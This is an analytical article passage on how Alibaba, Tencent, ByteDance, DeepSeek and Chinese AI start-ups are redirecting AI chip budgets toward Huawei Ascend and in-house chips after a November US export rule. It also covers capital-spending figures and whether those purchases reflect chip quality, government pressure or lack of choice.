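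Alibaba and ByteDance, like Tencent, are moving part of their budgets to Chinese chips. Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. Some of the money will go to chipmakers the companies own or support. Alibaba plans to buy more from T-Head, its own chip division, Tencent may buy more from Enflame, which it backs, and ByteDance will spend more on chips it designs itself. This helps them get around Huawei's shortage and makes them less dependent on Huawei, whose cloud business competes with theirs.

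Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made the strongest claim for domestic chips, telling analysts that T-Head's current products can support the training of even ultra-large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has a lot to gain if investors believe this. Wu also said that the new rules would affect the following year's products and that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent. He said T-Head would not increase production much until 2027 or 2028, so if he is right about what the chips can do, Alibaba's problem is getting enough of them.

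Start-ups have fewer options. Moonshot abandoned a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh, and warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, although it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend. The rule was only days old when Reuters reported this delay, so other causes may also have contributed. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, Kok and colleagues report.

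DeepSeek had begun to move toward Huawei's chips before the rule. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that the company is also helping to design future Ascend chips. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that buyers like DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The fourth-quarter date and the longer wait can both be right if DeepSeek gets a small first delivery and has to wait for the rest.

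Some of the alarm in late November was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and had little to do with chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a simultaneous crackdown on the practice by American laboratories. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the American lead could grow to nine months, from three to six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also links a nine-month lag to export controls and immature chips. But according to Parekh, the researchers' estimate assumed that distillation became impossible, and it predated the new chip rule.

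The loss of future computing power may be larger than the immediate loss. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas capacity available to Chinese companies would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The expected increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026. Replacing it would take about 3.5 million Ascend 950s.

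### Capital spending

Chinese cloud companies have more money for AI than Chinese chipmakers can absorb. Ganglani reports that Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. That spending, which also covers buildings and other equipment, is about what Huawei expects to earn from Ascend chips in the whole year. Alibaba spent another 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60 percent.

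American cloud companies still spend far more, about seven times as much in late 2025 by McGuire's count. Tencent's and Alibaba's combined spending has since nearly tripled, so the ratio has fallen unless American spending has grown as fast. One quarter may not be typical, however, and Tencent expects to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If Chinese companies could buy only domestic hardware, the gap in computing power would also be wider than the gap in spending. The CloudMatrix in the earlier example cost 50 percent more than Nvidia racks of the same peak speed, and at that premium a sevenfold gap in spending would mean about a tenfold gap in computing power.

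McGuire blamed the low Chinese spending mainly on a shortage of chips, but weak demand for AI services could also explain it. The reaction to the November rule supports McGuire's explanation. Three of the sources cited by AsiaOne expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, but the companies could have moved their entire Nvidia budgets to domestic chips if those were good enough and available.

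Alibaba may also lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data-center capacity. At the 910C's power draw, including cooling, 20 GW could power about 12 million chips, eight times as many as Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The chips were the reason to build less, since China's electricity supply didn't change in November.

### Quality, pressure or lack of choice

Huawei's sales figures don't show whether companies buy its Ascend chips because the products are good, because the government wants them to, or because they can't get anything else.

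Government pressure is part of why Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips. Beijing has ordered state-backed data centers to replace foreign chips and held back most of the H200s that companies ordered. It would have little need to do this if companies preferred Huawei's chips. Blocking the H200s did little for Huawei's sales in 2026, because Huawei was already selling everything it made, and it left China with less computing power that year. Beijing presumably accepted this to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market later and to make developers write software for Chinese chips.

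Lack of choice explains the timing better than confidence in domestic chips does. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were planning to spend billions on Nvidia hardware in 2027 and began to shift the money to domestic chips only after the US rule. They still haven't decided how much to shift, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. A company that thought domestic chips were just as good would have little reason to wait, unless it doubted that it could get enough of them.

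Quality matters most in serving models. Tencent's account of its cloud business matches the test results, and demand for the 950PR rose when DeepSeek V4 ran well on it. For training, the companies' behavior suggests the opposite. DeepSeek is the main exception. It made domestic training a priority while other companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. But DeepSeek was also short of computing power, and after failing to train R2 on Ascend, its plan depends on Huawei's next chips.

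Foreign customers would provide a cleaner test, because most of them can buy from Nvidia and don't answer to Beijing. If many of them rent Ascend 950s at prices that cover Huawei's costs, pressure or a lack of alternatives is unlikely to explain their choice.
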